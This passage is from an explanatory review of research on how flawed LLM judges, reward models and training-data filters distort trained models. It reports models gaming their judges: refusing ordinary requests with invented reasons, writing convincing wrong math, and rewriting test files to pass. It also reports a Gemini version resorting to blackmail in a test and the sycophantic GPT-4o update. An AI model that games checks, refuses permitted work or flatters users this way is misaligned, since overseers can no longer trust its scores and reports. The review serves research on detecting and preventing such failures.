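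Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found the same divergence when training Qwen3-8B. The score GPT-4o-mini gave the model on difficult medical questions rose to 72%, while the score from Claude Sonnet 4.6, the stronger judge, peaked at 31% around step 240 and then declined. In science, the stronger judge's score fell 22 points from its peak. The two studies are not fully independent, since both come largely from the company Scale AI and share a weak judge and a rubric collection, but they trained different models and used different reference judges.

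As a remedy, Yang and colleagues randomly left out 30% to 50% of each rubric's criteria at every step, so that no single criterion always earned a reward. This raised the scores the stronger judge gave the 8-billion-parameter model late in training by up to 2 points in medicine and 7 in science. Scores still declined, however, and in science they fell 16 to 18 points from their peak.

### A better judge does not repair a bad rubric

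A model can also exploit a rubric that the judge applies correctly. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare answers from the medical model trained with the strong judge to answers from the original model. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the questions when it used the rubric, but without the rubric the same three judges preferred the original model on 78.4%.

On a scale from 1 to 7, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. The rubrics probably explain much of this, because about 90% of their weight was for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 9% was for being correct or leaving something out. It is much easier to list what a good answer should contain than every way it could go wrong.

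If the true reward is the quality of the whole answer, many of the verdicts that made the answers worse were false positives, and checking the judge against the rubric would not find them.

Using the strong judge in place of the weak one still helped, cutting the loss in overall quality from 2.26 to 0.95 points in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. However, the link to the rubrics' weights is only a correlation, because the researchers did not train a model on rebalanced rubrics. They also ran each setup only once.

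### Answers that also mislead the reference judge

All of these studies treat a stronger model's verdict as a stand-in for the true reward. Liu and colleagues show how that can go wrong. They trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce the scores of a reference judge, GPT-OSS-120B. Some of the small judges gave a score immediately, while others reasoned first, after learning from the reference judge's written reasoning. They then used these small judges to train three models for up to 1,200 steps.

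Models trained with judges that did not reason earned nearly the maximum score from their own judge, while their score from the reference judge showed the familiar rise and fall. Larger judges delayed the fall, but neither a judge with 14 billion parameters nor a drift penalty prevented it.

In training with the reasoning judges, the reference judge's score kept rising, especially fast after 700 to 1,000 steps. A Llama model had learned to raise its score by refusing ordinary requests, inventing a reason for refusing, and adding text that led the judge to approve. Liu and colleagues found this in all 100 answers they inspected. They rewrote the reference judge's instructions several times, but it still approved such answers.

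The answers also misled GPT-4.1, which was not used in the training. On the creative writing section of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark that GPT-4.1 judges, this 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 89.6%, above DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5. The two Qwen models scored lower on that section.

The small judges had probably learned the reference judge's weaknesses along with its standards. When Liu and colleagues trained reasoning judges without the reference judge's written reasoning, models trained with those judges no longer scored well with the reference judge. A judge's agreement with the reference on a fixed test did not predict how well its models would score. A 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge agreed with the reference slightly less than a 14-billion-parameter judge that did not reason (85.9 against 87.8, where 100 is perfect agreement), yet the reference judge scored models trained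 with the smaller judge much higher.

A fall in the reference judge's score, like those Mahmoud, Yang and their colleagues measured, is stronger evidence than a rise. Training pushes a model towards answers that fool judges, so a higher score can mean either that the answers are better or that they fool the reference judge too.

### More convincing without being more correct

In mathematics, an answer key can show whether a higher score from a judge reflects better answers. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had Qwen3-4B answer school mathematics problems and judge its own answers without a key, then trained it to prefer the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected. Zhou deliberately kept the model's accuracy low by having it answer without first reasoning. After two rounds, the judge accepted 94% of answers, up from 72%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%.

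Training hardly changed the number of wrong answers but made them more convincing. In a sample of 128 questions, a copy of the judge from before training accepted 65% of the model's wrong answers before the model was trained and 89% afterwards. The accepted wrong answers were neatly written but contained arithmetic errors. They also misled judges from other model families, including a Gemma judge whose acceptance rate for wrong answers rose from 76% to 92%. When Zhou instead rewarded answers that matched the answer key, the judge's acceptance rate rose no more than accuracy, which increased by 3 points.

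How far a judge can overestimate a model depends on how often the model is wrong. With $c$ for the share of right answers and $a$ and $f$ for the rates at which the judge accepts right and wrong ones, the overestimate is

$$ca + (1-c)f - c = (1-c)f - c(1-a) \le 1 - c.$$

When a model's accuracy is 20%, a judge can overestimate it by at most 80 percentage points, and Zhou measured an overestimate of 74. When the model could reason before answering, its accuracy was 84% and the overestimate was 9 points. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the judge slightly underestimated the model. Chance also plays a part, since only three of five runs with a Gemma model showed the effect.

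Telling the judge to recompute the answer helped little; it still accepted 72% of wrong answers. When it had to write down its own answer before using the model's answer, it accepted only 1.2% of wrong ones. The judge could solve 93% of the problems by itself, but seeing a finished answer had biased its grading.

Zhou then used a version of this method as the reward. The judge solved each problem without seeing the model's answer, and accepted that answer only if it matched its own. It accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, but the model's accuracy did not improve. The method works only if the judge can solve the problems and the answers can be matched exactly. In a programming test, a small judge whose own solutions were mostly wrong overestimated the programs it selected by 64 points with the method and 59 without it.

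### Judge ability or the gap

How fast a model learns to fool its judge might depend on how good the judge is, or on how much better the judge is than the model. Wang (2026) tested this in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* with 12 pairings of a model and a judge on school mathematics. The judges had no answer key. Before training, Wang measured each judge's ability by its *AUC*, the chance that it scores a random right answer above a random wrong one. The table shows the results for a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters, which solved 33% of the test problems before training.

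| Judge | AUC | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted late in training | Accuracy after 150 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.74 | 45% | 99% | 9% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.76 | 43% | 99% | 2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.76 | 45% | 91% | 11% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.83 | 27% | 89% | 21% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.84 | 28% | 76% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.84 | 27% | 86% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.89 | 16% | 47% | 33% |

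Better judges were fooled less. Across all 12 pairings, the correlation between AUC and how thoroughly the model fooled the judge was −0.69. But AUC leaves a lot unexplained. For example, the OLMo and Llama judges with 7 and 8 billion parameters looked almost the same before training but ended 13 points apart.

The results on speed are less certain. Wang planned two comparisons to test whether judge ability or the gap between judge and model better predicts how soon a model fools its judge. The two explanations predicted opposite results in each. In one, the judge in the pairing with the larger gap should have resisted longer if the gap mattered more, but its model fooled it 3.5 times sooner. The second comparison also favored judge ability. Still, 12 pairings are too few to separate the two explanations statistically, as Wang says.

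Mahmoud and colleagues found some further evidence that the judge matters more. They repeated the medical training with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and models of 14 and 32 billion parameters, and the share of new credits that were wrong rose by about 25 percentage points at every size. Neither study tests a judge much weaker than the model it trains. The only judge in Wang's study that was smaller than its model could solve about as many problems as the model.

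None of Wang's judges raised average accuracy by more than 4 points at any stage. For the larger of the two trained models (1.5 billion parameters), a reward based on the answer key raised accuracy by 5.4 points, so the judges were at least part of the reason for the smaller gains. The smaller model showed no clear gain even with the key, so its lack of progress may have had other causes, but training with the key did not produce the steep losses seen with the weaker judges.

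### The preference for long answers

The best-known bias that models inherit from judges is a preference for long answers. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with reward models. On a set of general questions, the average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens. When they compared answers of similar length from before and after training, only 2% of the gain in reward remained. The share was 27% for dialogue and 53% for technical questions.

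Another model was trained with a reward that depended only on length. Language models acting as raters preferred its answers to the original model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% for the model trained with the full reward model. The raters may have been biased toward long answers, but the result suggests that training with the full reward model did little beyond making answers longer.

The reward model amplified the bias towards longer answers. People's choices in the preference data favoured them only slightly, but the reward model's scores on the general questions had a correlation of 0.72 with length. Length penalties and similar measures limited the growth of answers but also reduced reward, and some stopped the model being trained from learning.

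Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on school mathematics. The test compared a wrong answer with a short right one and with a padded version of the same right answer. All five models had a length bias, but not all in the same direction. An older model favoured padding, while several newer ones penalised it so heavily that they sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long right one. The newer models' developers had chosen training data to remove the old bias and had overcorrected. The paper also warns that correcting one bias can push training towards another.

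These measurements are of judges, not of models trained with them, so they do not show that newer models have inherited the judges' preference for short answers. Training with other kinds of judge can still make answers longer. The medical answers that Mahmoud and colleagues' rubrics rewarded became much longer and contained more false claims, but in Zhou's main experiment the wrong answers that fooled the judge became shorter.

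Fein and colleagues found a more consistent bias against expressions of doubt. All five reward models scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated plainly than when it included a note of uncertainty. When only the right answer expressed doubt, the models' accuracy at picking it fell by an average of 22.6%.

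## Filters and labels on training data

The judges in the last three sections scored answers that the trained model had written. A quality filter judges documents that people wrote, so the model cannot learn to trigger the filter's mistakes, but those mistakes still affect the model by changing its training data. Researchers can easily measure a filter's errors by checking a sample of its verdicts, but they have to train a model on the filtered text to find out whether those errors matter, and many studies don't do this.

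### How FineWeb-Edu selects its pages

FineWeb-Edu is a large collection of educational web pages for pretraining, filtered from a parent collection called FineWeb. Its makers first had a large model, Llama-3-70B, score a sample of pages from 0 to 5 against a list of criteria. They then trained a much smaller classifier, with 110 million parameters, to predict those scores, and ran it on FineWeb's billions of pages. The next model is trained only on pages that reach a threshold score, usually 3.

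The gap between the classifier's score and a person's score has two parts:

$$s_{\text{classifier}} - s_{\text{human}} = (s_{\text{classifier}} - s_{\text{LLM}}) + (s_{\text{LLM}} - s_{\text{human}}).$$

Testing the classifier against more of the large model's scores measures only how closely the classifier matches the model. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, measured how far the model's scores differ from people's. They gave master's students the model's instructions and had three students score each of 100 pages. The students' scores averaged 0.77 points lower than those of Llama 3.1 70B. With a gap of that size, a page the model scores 3 would get about 2.2 from people and miss the threshold. The gap on ordinary pages may differ, because the researchers picked pages on which style easily swayed the classifier.

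To find those pages, the researchers told another large model to rewrite 100,000 FineWeb pages in the style of a Wikipedia article, keeping the information and changing only the presentation. They then scored both versions of each page with the FineWeb-Edu classifier and two similar classifiers from Nvidia.

| Classifier | Mean score, original | Mean score, rewritten | Pages that rose from 2 or lower to at least 3 |
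|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 6% |
| NemoCurator Nemotron | 1.18 | 1.59 | 5% |
| NemoCurator Mixtral | 1.17 | 1.60 | 7% |

Rewriting pages in an encyclopaedic style raised their FineWeb-Edu classifier scores in all 26 subject areas the researchers checked. Some of the increase may be deserved, since a clear rewrite of a messy page could well be easier to learn from. But a filter that favours this style will also reject useful pages written in other styles. The trained model can't exploit this error, but Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz warn that someone could use the style to get chosen content into its training data.

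They trained no model on the pages, so the experiment shows a bias in the filter and leaves open whether a model inherits it.

### Length as a stand-in for quality

Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, did train models. They studied filters like Olmo 3's, which learn to tell a small set of good examples from ordinary web pages, and kept only the highest-scoring share of the web. An ideal classifier of this kind gives a document $x$ the score

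$$s(x) = \frac{p_{\text{good}}(x)}{p_{\text{good}}(x) + p_{\text{web}}(x)},$$

where $p_{\text{good}}$ and $p_{\text{web}}$ measure how common such documents are among the good examples and on the web.

Suppose recipes make up 10% of the good examples and 10% of the web, while logic puzzles make up 1% of the good examples and 0.1% of the web. The filter scores recipes at 0.5 and puzzles at 0.91, although the good examples contain ten times as many recipes. It gives higher scores to whatever is more common in the good examples than on the web, even if that has nothing to do with why the developer chose them.

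The classifier learned to give short pages high scores when its good examples came from OpenOrca, a collection of questions and model-written answers whose texts are shorter than the typical web page. Changing the lengths of the OpenOrca examples did not remove the bias, which disappeared only when the researchers also matched the lengths of the web pages used as bad examples. A classifier trained with a different set of good examples, KnowledgePile, did not have this bias.

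Filtering still helped the models. Nait Saada and colleagues trained models with 350 million parameters on filtered pages and tested them on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. Accuracy generally rose as the filter became stricter with four of the five sets of good examples, but with the fifth, a collection of mathematical pages, it dipped when the filter was too strict.

However, the stricter filters often made the models worse at predicting the good examples themselves. When those examples came from OpenOrca or KnowledgePile, a model trained with the strictest filters predicted them less well than one trained on unfiltered pages. The researchers conclude that the filter helps mainly by removing bad pages, and that the pages it keeps do not closely resemble the good examples.

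The researchers also tested whether the scores rank pages by quality. If they do, a model trained on high-scoring pages should learn so efficiently that it predicts even low-scoring pages better than a model trained on those pages. This mostly held when the researchers artificially lowered quality by shuffling the words in some documents, but it did not hold for the filter's scores. Models trained on pages with middling scores did better on the top 5% of pages than a model trained on those top pages, possibly because the middling pages are more varied.

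So the filter had a measurable bias, yet the models trained on its choices scored better on benchmarks. These benchmarks test knowledge with multiple-choice questions, which can't show whether a model trained mostly on short pages also writes short answers. The models were also compared with models trained on unfiltered text, and a filter can improve on unfiltered text even if it makes many mistakes.

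### What a 95% filter leaves behind

Because harmful documents are rare, a safety filter can also remove more harmless documents than harmful ones. If 1% of a million documents are harmful, a filter that catches 95% of these and wrongly removes 5% of the rest will remove 9,500 harmful documents and 49,500 harmless ones.

| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 10,000 | 990,000 |
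| Removed | 9,500 | 49,500 |
| Left in the training data | 500 | 940,500 |

The filter reduces the harmful share from 1% to about 0.05%, but only 9,500 of the 59,000 documents it removes, or 16%, are harmful. It discards about five harmless documents for every harmful one. In a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless documents, 95% of its removals would be correct.

The damage from the discarded documents depends on which ones they are. If the 49,500 are a random 5% of the good data, losing them probably does little harm, because similar pages remain. If they include most pages about poisons, including those that explain how to treat poisoning, the model could learn little about that subject, although the filter's overall error rate is the same.

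Whether the remaining 500 matter depends on how they affect the trained model. The most controlled evidence comes from image generators. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained the same 1.2-billion-parameter model on collections that differed in how many unsafe images they contained. They then gave each trained model 9,000 prompts designed to elicit unsafe images and 1,000 ordinary ones, and used a safety classifier to judge the results.

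| Training images | Unsafe training images | Unsafe share of training data | Unsafe share of generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.9 million | 0 | 0% | 16.6% |
| 7.9 million | 96,000 | 1.2% | 20.6% |
| 1 million | 12,100 | 1.2% | 21.5% |
| 8.2 million | 412,000 | 5% | 25.5% |
| 1 million | 96,000 | 9.6% | 26.2% |
| 8.6 million | 829,000 | 9.6% | 26.4% |

The share of unsafe images mattered more than their number. The same 96,000 images had a much larger effect in a collection of 1 million than in one of 7.9 million. If the effect is roughly proportional at low levels, the 0.05% that the filter left in the example would add about 0.2 percentage points.

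Friedrich and colleagues trained a model without any images their classifier flagged as unsafe, but it still produced unsafe images. In case the classifier had missed some, they trained another model after removing every image that any of four classifiers flagged. This removed 14.7% of the collection, but the share of the model's images that were unsafe fell only to 13.6%. They think the model produces the remaining unsafe images by combining harmless elements. If so, even a perfectly accurate filter could not prevent them.

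With ordinary prompts, about 1% of the generated images were unsafe whatever the training data contained, so a developer who tested the models only on such prompts would have seen no effect from the filter. Text models may respond differently.

### Random label errors, token by token

A filter can also remove parts of a document. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to keep medical knowledge out of models trained on FineWeb-Edu while preserving knowledge of related subjects such as biology. Medicine was a harmless substitute for knowledge that a developer might want to exclude, such as how to make biological weapons.

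One study compared removing whole documents with removing individual tokens. The researchers labeled tokens using a tool that breaks down a language model's internal activity into features with descriptions such as "references to health and medical information". A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two medical features, or if it was next to a medical token and activated at least one. They then trained a smaller classifier to predict these labels, as in the FineWeb-Edu filter.

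Removing individual tokens worked far better than removing whole documents. With token filtering, the largest model (1.8 billion parameters) predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. With document filtering, it did as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one thirtieth. Yet the document classifier scored higher on its own test, with an F1 of 0.94 compared with 0.89 for the token classifier (1 is perfect). The scores are not directly comparable because the two tests used different labels, but they would have been a poor guide to which filter to choose. One reason token filtering worked better is that a document about another topic can include a few medical sentences, and a document filter has to keep or discard the whole document.

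Rathi and Radford then reversed some of the token classifier's labels at random. If the classifier is right on a share $a$ of tokens and the researchers reverse a share $r$ of its labels, the new error rate is

$$1 - a(1-r) - r(1-a).$$

If 89% of labels are correct and a random 10% of all labels are then reversed, the error rate rises from 11% to about 19%. It doesn't reach 21% because reversing a wrong label corrects it. The researchers trained models with up to 521 million parameters at each noise level. Even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective, but further increases had less effect once the error rate was already high.

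In reinforcement learning, a few random errors usually did little harm, because training compares answers and the right ones still scored higher on average. A filter makes no such comparison. If a filter meant to remove medical text misses a sentence, the model learns medicine from that sentence, no matter how many similar ones were removed. Removing a good sentence by chance does less harm, because plenty like it remain.

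A developer with a poor classifier may be able to compensate by removing more text. Rathi and Radford varied the threshold and found that removing more text brought large enough models closer to the goal of knowing little about medicine but a lot about other subjects. It also made the models somewhat worse at everything. Removing more text is easier for a developer with plenty of data than for one who needs every page.

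Errors can also enter earlier, in the labels that train the classifier. The researchers had a weak classifier label text and then trained a stronger one on those labels. The stronger classifier became more accurate than the weak one when trained on token labels, but less accurate when trained on document labels. They did not train language models on text filtered this way, but the result suggests a risk for any filter that learns document scores from an imperfect judge.

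When the researchers trained the filtered models to refuse medical questions, the document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. No check of the filter would have revealed this side effect. The model trained with medical tokens removed refused medical questions twice as often as an unfiltered model, with no notable increase in other refusals.

### Warning tags in place of removal

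Removing every harmful page from the training data can make a model less safe. *Safety Pretraining* trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different versions of the data, fine-tuned them briefly on school mathematics, and measured how often they complied with harmful requests.

| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| All pages | 38.8% |
| Only pages with the lowest risk score | 43.8% |
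| The same, plus rewritten versions of mildly to moderately risky pages | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusals based on the most harmful pages | 25.1% |
| The same, plus lessons on why such content is harmful | 20.0% |

The researchers explain the second row by saying that a model that has never seen harmful content does not learn how to respond to it. That seems to conflict with the token-filtered model's good refusals. Rathi and Radford suggest that the two tasks differ because a model with no medical training text can recognise medical questions as unfamiliar, while toxic requests consist mostly of ordinary words that the model has seen many times.

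Developers can keep harmful pages and label them instead of removing them. This approach originated with *conditional training*, a 2023 method by Korbak and colleagues that marks training text as good or bad. The developer then supplies the good mark when the model generates text. In models with around 100 million parameters, this method produced less toxic text than fine-tuning did.

The warning tokens in *Safety Pretraining* amount to 5% of an unsafe passage's length. When the model writes, a search procedure extends several candidate texts at once. At each step it checks how likely the model is to produce the warning token next, drops the half of the candidates where this is most likely, and continues with the most probable of the rest.

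When the researchers added the tags to the other measures, about 8% of harmful requests succeeded after the mathematics fine-tuning, compared with about 30% when they introduced the tags only after pretraining. Labels that a model sees throughout pretraining therefore seem to have a more lasting effect, so wrong labels are also more of a concern. For example, if the classifier often flags computer code, the model could learn to predict the warning token near code, and the search would steer it away from harmless programs.

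The classifier released with that project makes many such mistakes. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* used it to score training data from 0 to 5, treated scores of 3 or more as harmful, and then had Claude Opus 4.6 rescore samples of the flagged documents. Of 975 documents that the classifier had scored 5, Claude gave only 2.7% the same score and rated 61% as benign. It also lowered the score of 85% of the documents that the classifier had scored 3, which put them below the threshold.

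In that data, 2.7% of documents scored 3, 1% scored 4 and 1% scored 5. A filter with a threshold of 3 would remove 47,000 documents in every million, and at least 29,000 of those removals would be mistakes according to Claude's scores. The audit covered only flagged documents, so it doesn't show how many harmful ones the classifier missed. Claude's scores could be too lenient, as nobody reports checking them against human scores.

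These mistakes did little harm in that project because the researchers used the labels to insert short first-person comments about the values at stake, not to remove the flagged documents or tag them as dangerous. They also deliberately added comments to an equal amount of harmless text. In smaller test runs, commenting on both harmful and harmless documents gave better results than commenting on only one kind. A false alarm therefore only added another comment to a harmless page.

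Tests for *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* give some evidence on whether the wrong tags in the earlier project did lasting harm. The tagged model refused 33.2% of harmless requests, about twice as many as comparable models. When the researchers gave the same pretrained model their own chat training, the rate fell to 17.3%. Most of the excess refusals therefore came from the chat training, not the tags. But the tests used harmless requests that look harmful, so they would not show whether a model had become worse at writing code.

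### One dialect through two judges

Both filters and reward models have been used to judge text in African American English. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) searched 12 pretraining collections for documents in the dialect, which they call African American Language. These made up at most 0.18% of the documents in any collection, and 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu. In a sample of FineWeb, the collection that was filtered to make FineWeb-Edu, the share was about 30 times higher.

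Part of that drop is due to genre rather than dialect, because much of this text comes from song lyrics and social media, which a filter for educational pages would reject in any variety of English. The researchers therefore ran 16 filters on texts in both African American English and the mainstream English associated with white Americans. Most of the filters were more likely to keep the mainstream texts, particularly among lyrics and social media posts.

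Even a plain list of banned words can remove a disproportionate share of the text in one dialect. C4, a text collection from 2020, has versions with and without such a filter. Based on counts from Deas and colleagues, the filter removed about 8% of all documents but 37% of those classified as African American English.

The classifier that found these documents also makes mistakes. When three native speakers checked a sample, they saw features of the dialect in fewer than half of the texts, and many of the others were lists of search terms or rappers' names. The true share of dialect texts is therefore probably even lower than the counts suggest. Not every removal is a loss, since the researchers estimate that more than a quarter of the dialect texts in C4 may be inappropriate for a model to produce, for instance because they reinforce stereotypes. However, the native speakers agreed little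 on which texts these were.

Reward models, which are used much later in training, have a similar bias. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) compared reward models' scores for matched texts in African American English and mainstream English. The models were 4% less accurate on average at predicting human preferences on the African American English texts, and they often gave those texts lower scores than the mainstream versions.

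No one appears to have measured the combined effect of the filter and a biased reward model on a single model, so it is unclear whether the losses add up. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) describes the findings as evidence of bias across the whole training process, but neither study of the judges trained a model. Measuring the combined effect would take at least four models, trained with and without the filter and with a biased or a corrected reward model.

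The Price equation predicts, roughly, that a small training step changes a rare trait's share $T$ by $\eta\,T\,g$, where $\eta$ is the step size and $g$ is the difference in average reward between answers with the trait and answers without it. The share therefore shrinks by the same percentage whether the trait is rare or very rare, so the losses from filtering and from training with the reward model multiply. If filtering left a model that wrote in the dialect a third as often, and training with the reward model then halved that, the model would write in the dialect a sixth as often as it would have without either.

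Haq and Saldías tested how two already trained models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL-8B, respond to prompts that imitate African American or Singaporean English. They collected more than 24,000 answers. The models almost never refused these prompts, and their answers were slightly closer to a Wikipedia reference than their answers to standard English prompts. The answers were also more negative in tone on sensitive topics. When a user stated in standard English that he was Black, refusals increased.

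Fewer refusals and closer answers are not what we would expect if filters and reward models simply made a model worse at serving dialect speakers. But the prompts were short imitations of dialect, and the test can't separate the effects of the models' filters, reward models and safety training.

### Hacked examples that pass the tests

When developers train a model on another model's worked answers, they usually keep only the answers that pass an automatic check. Any exploitable error in this filter lets bad examples through. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) traced such examples from the filter into reinforcement learning.

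In their task, a model has to combine given numbers into a sum that equals a target. It can edit both the problem file and the test file, so instead of solving the problem it can cheat by rewriting the test to always pass or by changing the target to an easier one. The researchers can check the arithmetic exactly, so they know whether each passing answer is genuine.

Researchers collected about 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. The model had occasionally cheated when it could not find a solution, and about 1.2% of the remaining examples were cheats. The filter kept them because a successful cheat, by definition, passes the test.

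Without these examples, six of eight models did not learn to cheat during reinforcement learning. The researchers then took models that had not learned to cheat, trained them on the filtered examples, and repeated the reinforcement learning. All of them almost never cheated at first, but Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B came to cheat on 80% to 90% of problems during training. Qwen2.5-7B reached 96% in the final test. In many cases, the models cheated where they could already produce correct solutions.

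The filter's error grew from 1.2% of the examples to nearly all of the model's answers. Imitation led the models to cheat, but only rarely. Reinforcement learning then used a test that accepts cheating, so it rewarded them each time they cheated.

The models also inherited the method of cheating. Qwen2.5-7B almost always rewrote the test file, as o4-mini had sometimes done. Qwen2.5-3B, which had learned to cheat without examples, always changed the target instead.

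Llama-3.1-8B hardly ever cheated even after training on the examples, and the cheating rates of Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%. To test whether the share of cheats had been too low to affect some models, Khalifa and colleagues trained three small models on sets of 2,000 examples, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were cheats.

| Model | Cheating after training with 5% cheats | With 10% or 20% cheats |
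|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | about 19% | about 45–52% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | about 40% | about 45–52% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | about 80% | about 80% |

Because the sets were the same size, the differences between columns must come from the share of cheats or from chance. The results for Llama-3.2-3B also suggest that the share of cheats matters more than the number, as with the image generators. The model cheated on less than 20% of problems after training on roughly 190 cheats among 15,599 examples, but on about 80% after training on 100 among 2,000. The larger set also trained it more on solving the problems honestly, which may be part of the reason.

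A filter of this kind can pass a hack from model to model, much as OpenAI's reuse of answers passed on creature words. Two defences are to check the examples more strictly and to change how later training uses them. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) trained a model on the same task with 15,000 examples, 10% of them cheats. Reinforcement learning on the faulty test alone soon led the model to abandon the arithmetic and edit the test file. A method that learns from the examples and the reward together kept cheating to a minimum and came close to the accuracy of a model trained on the true reward, even though its examples contained eight times the share of cheats. The researchers caution that the method will not always prevent hacking, and it may depend on the other 90% of the examples being honest.

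## Evidence from companies' own models

Unlike the experiments described so far, companies' investigations of a judge's errors usually start with an odd habit in a finished model and work back to the reward that might have caused it. Companies rarely retrain the model without that reward, so their accounts seldom include $b_0$, the rate of the behaviour under correct verdicts. This makes it harder to tell what caused the habit.

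### Creature words from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5

In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly familiar in conversation. OpenAI looked for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to check for those too. Since the launch, "goblin" had become 175% more common and "gremlin" 52% more common, but nobody was especially alarmed.

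The habit grew with GPT-5.4, and a second analysis traced much of it to one setting. Users could choose a personality for ChatGPT, and the "Nerdy" one came with instructions to be playful and to enjoy the strangeness of the world. This personality gave only 2.5% of ChatGPT's answers but accounted for 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". Mentions per answer were therefore about 78 times as frequent as elsewhere:

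$$\frac{66.7/2.5}{33.3/97.5} \approx 78.$$

The instructions alone could have produced many of these metaphors, so the concentration did not prove that a reward was responsible. OpenAI's staff then used Codex, the company's programming agent, to compare answers with and without creature words that the model had written for the same task during reinforcement learning. The reward for the Nerdy personality stood out because it gave higher scores to the answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" in 76.2% of the datasets they audited.

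OpenAI does not give the number of datasets, but a figure of 76.2% is only possible with at least 21 (16 out of 21). If each of 21 datasets had been equally likely to lean either way, 16 or more would have leaned towards creatures only about 1% of the time. The 1% figure slightly understates the case for chance, because OpenAI's staff picked out this reward for its unusual result.

Comparing answers to the same task rules out differences between questions, but not other differences between the answers. Those with goblins were probably more playful in general, and this reward was meant to encourage playfulness. They could have scored higher even if the word itself added nothing, just as headings spread when they accompany right answers. Replacing "goblin" with "bug" in otherwise identical answers and scoring both versions would test whether the word raised the score. OpenAI reports no such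 test and does not say what kind of judge gave the reward.

During training, OpenAI also tracked how often the model used creature words with and without the Nerdy instructions. The two rates rose by nearly the same proportion, although the reward applied only with the instructions. A language model gives each possible next token a score, and adding $\delta$ to a rare token's score multiplies its probability by about $e^{\delta}$. Training would therefore produce this pattern if it raised a creature word's score equally in every conversation. If the word rose from 1% to 3% of Nerdy answers, for example, a starting rate of 0.01% in other answers would rise to about 0.03%. OpenAI takes the parallel rise as evidence that the habit transferred from the Nerdy training, although a second reward that applied everywhere could also have raised both rates.

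The habit could also spread when a model's answers were reused as training data, as happened with the hacked solutions that passed Khalifa and colleagues' filter. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. It also found that mentioning raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had become a tic, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and creature words became rarer in GPT-5.4's answers. OpenAI also removed the reward from training and filtered out examples with creature words. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone knew the cause. That model never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI had to add an instruction to Codex to suppress these mentions.

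The drop in March shows only that the Nerdy setting made the model use the words more, since OpenAI had not retrained it. GPT-5.5 shows that the habit could persist without the setting, but the cause may have been the reward, the reused creature examples or both. Four short training runs could separate these causes by testing each combination of including or omitting the reward and the examples. OpenAI does not report any such runs, or figures for a model trained after both fixes.

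Filtering training examples may also remove less of a habit than developers expect. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied a version of Google's Gemini trained on worked answers without reinforcement learning. It sometimes confused dates, and it resorted to blackmail in a contrived test scenario. Both traits came largely from the model that wrote those answers. For some small sets of prompts, having a different model write the answers removed the traits, but deleting the prompts did not. Engels and Nanda could not identify what in the remaining examples carried the traits.

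Their evidence about cause is stronger than OpenAI's because they changed the examples and observed the effect on the trained model. Mentions of goblins are much easier to find in a dataset than a tendency to blackmail, so OpenAI's filter is more likely to work. But the playful style that came with the goblins would be harder to filter out.

### The flattering GPT-4o update

A reward can teach a model an unwanted habit even when the reward is based on data from people. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. It began withdrawing the update three days later. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

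OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, including changes to memory and the use of recent data. It also added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its "primary reward signal", which had been limiting flattery. It also believes that the ratings probably increased the flattery, because users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them.

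The ratings came from people, but nobody had rated the new answers that the model wrote during training, so a program presumably predicted how users would rate them. If so, its errors added to the users' own preference for agreement. OpenAI does not describe this step or say whether the primary signal came from a reward model, an LLM judge or some mixture. The update is therefore weaker evidence about automated judges than the creature words are.

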